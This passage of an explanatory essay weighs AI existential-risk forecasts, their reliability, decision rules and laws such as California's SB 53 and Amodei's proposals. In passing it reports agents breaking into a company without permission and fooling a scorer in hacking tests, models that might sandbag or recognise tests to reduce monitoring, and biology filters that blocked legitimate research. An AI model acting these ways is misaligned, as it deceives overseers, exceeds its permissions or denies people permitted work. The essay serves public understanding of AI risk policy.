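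A likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers a question brings to mind. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so 1% feels very low. They see odds used for lotteries and lightning strikes, where one in a million is ordinary. Someone who means "possible but very unlikely" could write either 1% or one in a million. The effect doesn't show which answer is too high or too low, because percentages can pull estimates up and odds can pull them down.

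The format may not be the only cause. One commenter suspected that examples of very unlikely events had influenced people more than the odds themselves. Another suggested giving both groups examples that ranged from a coin toss to rare accidents, which would help separate the two effects.

It is unclear how far this carries over to experts. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought experts would be less affected because most had already formed a view, and superforecasters because they are used to working with probabilities. Both points are plausible, but a critic replied that the effect could be much weaker than a factor of a million and still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by 10,000, the tournament's medians for extinction through AI would become about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and the gap between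 the groups would nearly vanish.

Those factors are invented, and an effect that large among experts would be surprising. Still, experts' answers can shift a good deal for other reasons. In the 2023 collaboration, concerned participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if AI first caused two mass killings of increasing size. Their median was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a more carefully worded version. The second figure was lower than the estimate they had given without assuming any killings.

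The people who report the answers can also misunderstand the details of a question. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after critics found an error in how it presented a question that involved predicting other people's answers. Readers who saw only the first version would have misunderstood what the number measured.

### Who took part and who dropped out

The tournament's experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a major threat to humanity. Attendance doesn't make the experts wrong, but it suggests that many of them had heard the arguments for that view among people who found them convincing.

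About half of the experts (51%) then dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, because most busy specialists wouldn't spend months debating the end of the world. If so, dropout would have raised the experts' median. But nobody tested the participants' personalities, and one who stayed to the end gave more ordinary reasons, including the prize money and a promise to finish.

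Another hint that temperament matters is that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They may have thought AI would make the other dangers worse, but some may just be more pessimistic. If so, a pessimist who says 10% and an optimist who says 1% could hold much the same beliefs about AI.

### How accurate each group has been

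By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the predictions. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. The biggest surprise was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

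This counts in the experts' favour and is a reason to be careful with superforecasters' predictions about the speed of AI. But experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in clean energy, and there the experts were further from the truth. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts in the two fields were different people, but specialists in general may expect too much of the technology they study, and AI happened to advance even faster than its specialists expected.

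Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, which is a good reason to prefer a group's median to a famous person's p(doom).

Forecasters who were more accurate on these questions were about as worried about existential risk as those who were less accurate, so their track records so far can't settle the dispute. The experts' better record on AI also doesn't directly support their higher estimates of catastrophe, because the sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI this century and disagreed mainly about what it would do.

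### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), arguing that putting a number on speculation makes it look like measurement. Their argument has three premises, one for each way a forecaster might justify a probability.

The first premise is that human extinction through AI has no good reference class, meaning a set of similar past events. An insurer can estimate the chance that a young driver will crash because it has records of millions of earlier young drivers. No comparable record exists for AI. The participants in the 2023 study could draw on many comparisons, including extinct mammals, the Industrial Revolution and the Y2K computer scare, and their answers depended heavily on which they chose. The premise is strong for extinction but much weaker for smaller disasters,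 because there are records of hospital attacks and blackouts.

The second premise is that nobody has a tested theory for calculating the risk. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth because they have thoroughly tested the laws of motion. Nobody has similarly tested laws for how a superintelligent system would behave or how governments would respond. Since 2024, experiments and real incidents have provided evidence about some early steps, such as whether agents break rules or can copy themselves, but estimates of the later steps still depend mainly on argument.

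The third is that no forecaster has a relevant track record. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were usually settled within two years, and nobody has shown that this skill extends to forecasts about 2100. Even waiting until then would reveal little. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, the probability of the lower figure rises only from 50% to 56%, because survival was likely either way.

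The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number rely on one anyway. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers implicitly use their own and other people's forecasts. A minister who spends nothing on AI safety acts as though the risk were small or the spending useless. Writing the forecast down lets others challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that explicit probabilities make it possible to track who is usually right about AI.

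The reply is partly correct. A choice does reveal something about the chooser's beliefs, but usually only a range of probabilities. Someone who buys a smoke alarm might put the yearly chance of a fire at 0.1% or at 5%, and the purchase doesn't show which. Scoring forecasts also works much better for AI progress than for extinction, as the third premise implies. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a figure such as 10% is too weak to justify a policy by itself, but a government still has to judge whether the risk is large enough to act on.

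Another option is to report ignorance openly. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with one side that certainly has a star and three others that might. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET calls the lower figure belief and the higher one plausibility. A single figure in the middle would not show that nobody has looked at three of the sides. The method suits AI risk because most of the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge rather than chance. Its weakness is that an honest range for the probability of extinction might be so wide that almost everyone in the debate could agree with it.

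### What incentives can show

People on each side often attribute the other's estimates to self-interest. A company that warns that its next model could be dangerous is also telling investors that the model will be powerful. It may also welcome strict rules if it can afford lawyers and safety tests that a small rival can't. This suspicion has some basis, but warnings can also drive away customers and invite rules the company doesn't want.

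Reassuring people can be just as profitable. A company that sells agents to hospitals needs hospital managers to believe the agents are safe. LeCun's start-up also gains if people think language models are a dead end.

Researchers also have a personal stake in the answer. Safety researchers depend on grants from people who think the danger is serious, and a reader of the institute's summary noted that these researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right. The same reader thought superforecasters would lose little personally by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. They may have more to lose than that, because forecasters build their reputations on questions where dramatic change is rare. A critic who has spent years calling AI overhyped would also find it embarrassing to change sides.

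Incentives affect how much a statement should count as evidence. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its model was dangerous, the warning is not evidence about the model's danger. If a researcher is three times as likely to resign in protest when the danger is serious as when it isn't, someone who had put the chance of serious danger at 10% should raise it to 25% after the resignation. The factor of three is invented, but a resignation is usually better evidence than a press release because the researcher gives up a good job.

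However, Coxon's resignation is mainly evidence that he believed what he said about Anthropic and OpenAI. It can't show whether humanity will survive the decade, because sincere people can be wrong. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, either. People who sell fire alarms benefit when homeowners worry about fires, but the risk of fire is still real.

Motives matter most when outsiders can't check a claim. OpenAI's admission that its staff misjudged warnings before the July attack is fairly easy to believe because it embarrassed the company. OpenAI also concluded that its products' usual safeguards make such break-ins far less likely. That may well be true, but the conclusion is good for business, so it needs an independent test more than the admission does.

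## How decisions are made without an agreed probability

Governments can't wait for experts to agree on a probability, because companies will go on releasing agents in the meantime, and letting them do so is also a decision. A government can compare expected losses, take precautions against anything irreversible, set a fixed limit on acceptable risk, or act only after someone has demonstrated harm. Two people who agree on every fact about AI agents may still want different laws because they prefer different decision rules.

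### Expected deaths

The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. A government that decides by expected value chooses the policy whose expected gains most exceed its expected losses. A highway authority makes a similar calculation when it works out whether a crash barrier would save enough lives to justify its price.

Multiplying the chance of an AI catastrophe by the number of people it would kill gives the expected deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey defines a catastrophe as killing at least 10% of humanity, or about 820 million people. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow, which gives at least 660,000 expected deaths. If progress is rapid, the forecast is 1%, which gives at least 8.2 million. Spread over about four years, that is at least 165,000 deaths a year with slow progress and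 at least two million with rapid progress, compared with about 1.2 million a year from road crashes.

Multiplying a median this way isn't strictly correct, because an expected value depends on the mean. Suppose five experts answer 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.08%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.08%, but the mean is 2.2%, which gives 18 million expected deaths instead of 660,000. The median would still be 0.08% if the highest answer were 90%, while the mean would fall to about 0.3% if that answer were removed. The figures of 660,000 and 8.2 million are therefore useful for judging the rough size of the problem, but they aren't the panel's own estimates.

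Many critics distrust any estimate that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge loss. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a billion lives in return. If you think his chance of doing it is too small to justify paying, he promises a trillion. A similar problem arises when a forecaster can't tell a 1 in 100,000 chance of an AI catastrophe from a 1 in 10 million chance, because the expected deaths could be 8,200 or 82. The objection is much weaker if the chance is 1%, since people routinely insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any one year. Narayanan and Kapoor make a better objection at that level, that nobody has a reliable way to arrive at the 1%.

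A minister also needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. A rule that cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9% would save 820,000 expected lives, while one that only moved the same work to another country might save none.

Decisions about delaying AI should also count the lives it might save. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If delaying AI by a year postponed treatments that would have prevented 1% of those deaths (an invented figure), about 600,000 more people would die. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, the delay would have to remove more than 90% of the risk in LEAP's slow scenario, but only about 7% in the rapid one. The 7% figure is probably too low, because faster progress should also bring more cures. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to ask about AI's benefits in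 its next survey, so the same panel may estimate both the risks and the benefits.

False alarms also do harm. The filters on Claude Fable 5.2, the publicly available version of Anthropic's model, block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security. Some of the people they stop are presumably working on medicines. Anthropic reduced biology blocks by about 40% from the previous version and maintains that the protection is as strong as before. If so, crude filters caused much of the earlier harm, and it could be avoided without accepting more danger.

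### Precaution, fixed limits and proof of harm

The precautionary principle gives extra weight to irreversible harm. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The argument for applying the principle to AI is that extinction would be permanent, whereas a company that delays a safe system by a year can still release it.

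This rule is appealing largely because it doesn't require a precise probability. But it does require some way to decide which threats are plausible, or it would forbid almost everything. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a cure arrives. Amodei fears that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first if democratic countries stop developing it. Precaution is therefore most convincing when the measure has few drawbacks, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and much harder to apply to a permanent halt.

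Aviation and nuclear regulators use fixed limits on risk. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually interpret as no more than once in a billion flight hours. The American nuclear regulator's benchmark for damage to a reactor core is once in 10,000 years of operation. Because the limits are fixed, nobody has to debate again, for each new aircraft design, how many lives a cheaper flight is worth.

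Even LEAP's most reassuring forecast, a 0.08% chance over four years, works out to about 1 in 5,000 per year, twice the nuclear benchmark. That benchmark is for core damage, which may kill nobody. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark applies to each reactor separately and LEAP's figure covers all AI systems together.

It is hard to show that an AI system meets a fixed limit because a neural network, unlike an aircraft, has no parts with known failure rates. By the statistical rule of three, testers who relied only on failure-free operation would need about three billion hours of it to show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. Regulators who required that much testing would approve nothing, but if they accepted a company's word instead, they would not be enforcing the limit.

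Acting only on demonstrated harm avoids these guesses. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic favoured something close to this approach in 2023 and 2024 because regulators often lack the information to make good trade-offs, and nobody then knew what form AI's dangers would take. Early rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. The approach works well for harms that are frequent and small enough to learn from, such as minor car crashes, but badly if the first clear case is a catastrophe. The threat of lawsuits would also deter companies too little, because no company could pay for a million deaths.

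People who accept this rule can still disagree about what counts as a demonstration. The July attack proved that agents would break into a company without permission, but not that they would kill anyone.

### California's threshold

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk without giving a probability. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the risk must be "foreseeable and material". A model must be liable to contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

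- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, lists the death toll and these three routes as if any one were enough, but the law requires both the harm and at least one route. The law's threshold resembles LEAP's fifty deaths or $100 billion, but the law also counts serious injuries and sets the financial threshold at $1 billion.

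The definition excludes a thousand hospital deaths if each happens in a separate incident. It also excludes harm from lawful activity by the federal government, so the law would probably not cover a military system that misidentified a school as a target. These are two of the dangers that most worry people in the third camp.

A law's choice of adjective matters when probabilities are low, because a disaster with a 1% chance may well be foreseeable, but few people would call it probable. FPF contrasts the California law with New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

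SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they know, and it gives the state no power to block a model. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, assess whether their models could pose such a risk, and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

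The July attack may not count as a critical safety incident. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, and two of those require a death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking. Whether fooling a scorer meets this definition could be disputed.

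In its findings for SB 53, the legislature lists malicious use, malfunctions and loss of control, and calls for balancing AI's benefits against its risks. The law therefore doesn't depend on any one camp being right. It is based on the premise that the state knows too little to set limits and should first collect evidence. From 2027 a state office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, which should help fill the gaps in data that make forecasts so uncertain.

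### What a company means by "low"

Companies also have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 changed the rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low", because the company had become less certain after the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. This change was modestly precautionary, since greater uncertainty alone was enough to make the rating worse. In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations from Mythos 5.2 as low.

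The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. If one did, the company thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

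Readers can give these words very different values. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, there is a 0.8% chance of hidden misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain. If the words mean 0.1% and 75%, the chance is 0.025%, about a thirtieth as much. Both readings are reasonable, but the first gives a probability ten times LEAP's slow-progress forecast for a catastrophe by 2030, and the second gives one well below it. However, not every failure of the safeguards would kill a tenth of humanity.

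The "low" rating is also limited to misalignment, and Anthropic assesses misuse separately. According to the same system card, Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic limits that danger by restricting who can use Mythos and putting filters on Fable. The rating doesn't cover future models either, so Hubinger can call the present risk low and still fear extinction within a decade.

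Anthropic acknowledges several ways the rating could be wrong. Models might recognise tests more often than researchers believe, or gain new abilities suddenly as they grow. They might also "sandbag", or perform below their ability during an assessment. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is weak evidence for anyone who doesn't already trust Claude.

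Outside reviewers have mostly accepted the rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk was low. METR had far more access for a second review, which covered the danger that AI speeds up its own development. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

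A disagreement like that is hard to settle when the threshold is vague. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the low rating for misalignment but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below its next danger level. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what number would have changed the answer. This is a good criticism, since aircraft manufacturers don't get to decide what counts as extremely improbable after seeing the results.

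### Amodei's proposals for law

By June 2026 Amodei thought the dangers had become clear enough for binding rules. He proposed treating advanced models like aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to block those that posed unacceptable risks. A draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in October defined such a power narrowly. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could stop a release only if the model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to block the release.

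Any death threshold excludes cases just below it. TechSpot joked about this, saying that 49 deaths would apparently be fine. Fifty is a low number for a law about catastrophes, and the standard of proof is a more serious concern. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the draft set an enormously high bar for the government. SB 53 uses nearly the same death toll to decide what companies must assess and disclose, and disclosing a 1% risk is fairly easy. Persuading a judge to stop a product because of a 1% risk would be much harder, especially if the evidence were a forecast that experts dispute.

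In his essay of 30 November, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He proposed five principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, sets out in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, rather than only at release.
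2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases.
3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. After building a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work.
5. A qualified agency would set levels of ability that models could not exceed unless safety had improved to match.

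The first and third principles collect information, as SB 53 does. The fourth is a precaution against runaway self-improvement, and the last is a fixed limit, although Amodei proposed no values for it. His proposal therefore doesn't depend on Hubinger's 10% or LEAP's 1% being right, but it does depend on the agency being able to recognise dangerous abilities and adequate safeguards. That is a large assumption, given how little outsiders agree about Anthropic's own thresholds.

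Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. On the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. Under the proposal, companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit.

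### Objections from both sides

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that testing and auditing are fixed costs, which large companies can afford but makers of many small custom models can't. The economics of this argument are sound, since a compliance cost of $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion and 20% at one with sales of $100 million.

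But Amodei wants the law to apply only to frontier companies, so it would spare most of the businesses that Sacks described. A start-up trying to catch up with Anthropic would still face the costs eventually. Exempting small companies also leaves a gap in the law, because people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards. According to SB 53's findings, such models may pose a catastrophic risk in future. Lawmakers therefore can't address more of Sacks's complaint without exempting more models from the law.

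Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk, which Sacks thinks is small. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he described fears about AI as "becoming a panic" and left safety to the developers. If he is right about the danger, even a modest burden on start-ups may be too much. Showing that Anthropic would profit from a rule doesn't establish that the risk is small.

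Others think the proposals are far too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban is the strongest form of precaution, and it makes most sense to someone who thinks careful engineering can't make such systems safe. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every country. Amodei's answer would help show whether he opposes a pause because he fears China would ignore it or because he believes AI can be built safely.

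Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that it can be enforced, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He accuses Anthropic of having written one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and another that it actually uses. Amodei wants existing liability law to remain in force alongside any new rules, so a company that followed them could still have to pay for harm it carelessly caused. That would somewhat discourage empty reports, but only about harms small enough for the company to pay for.

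Congress had passed none of this by early December. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a cool response from the White House. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after their survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count towards the forecast because both models had already been released.
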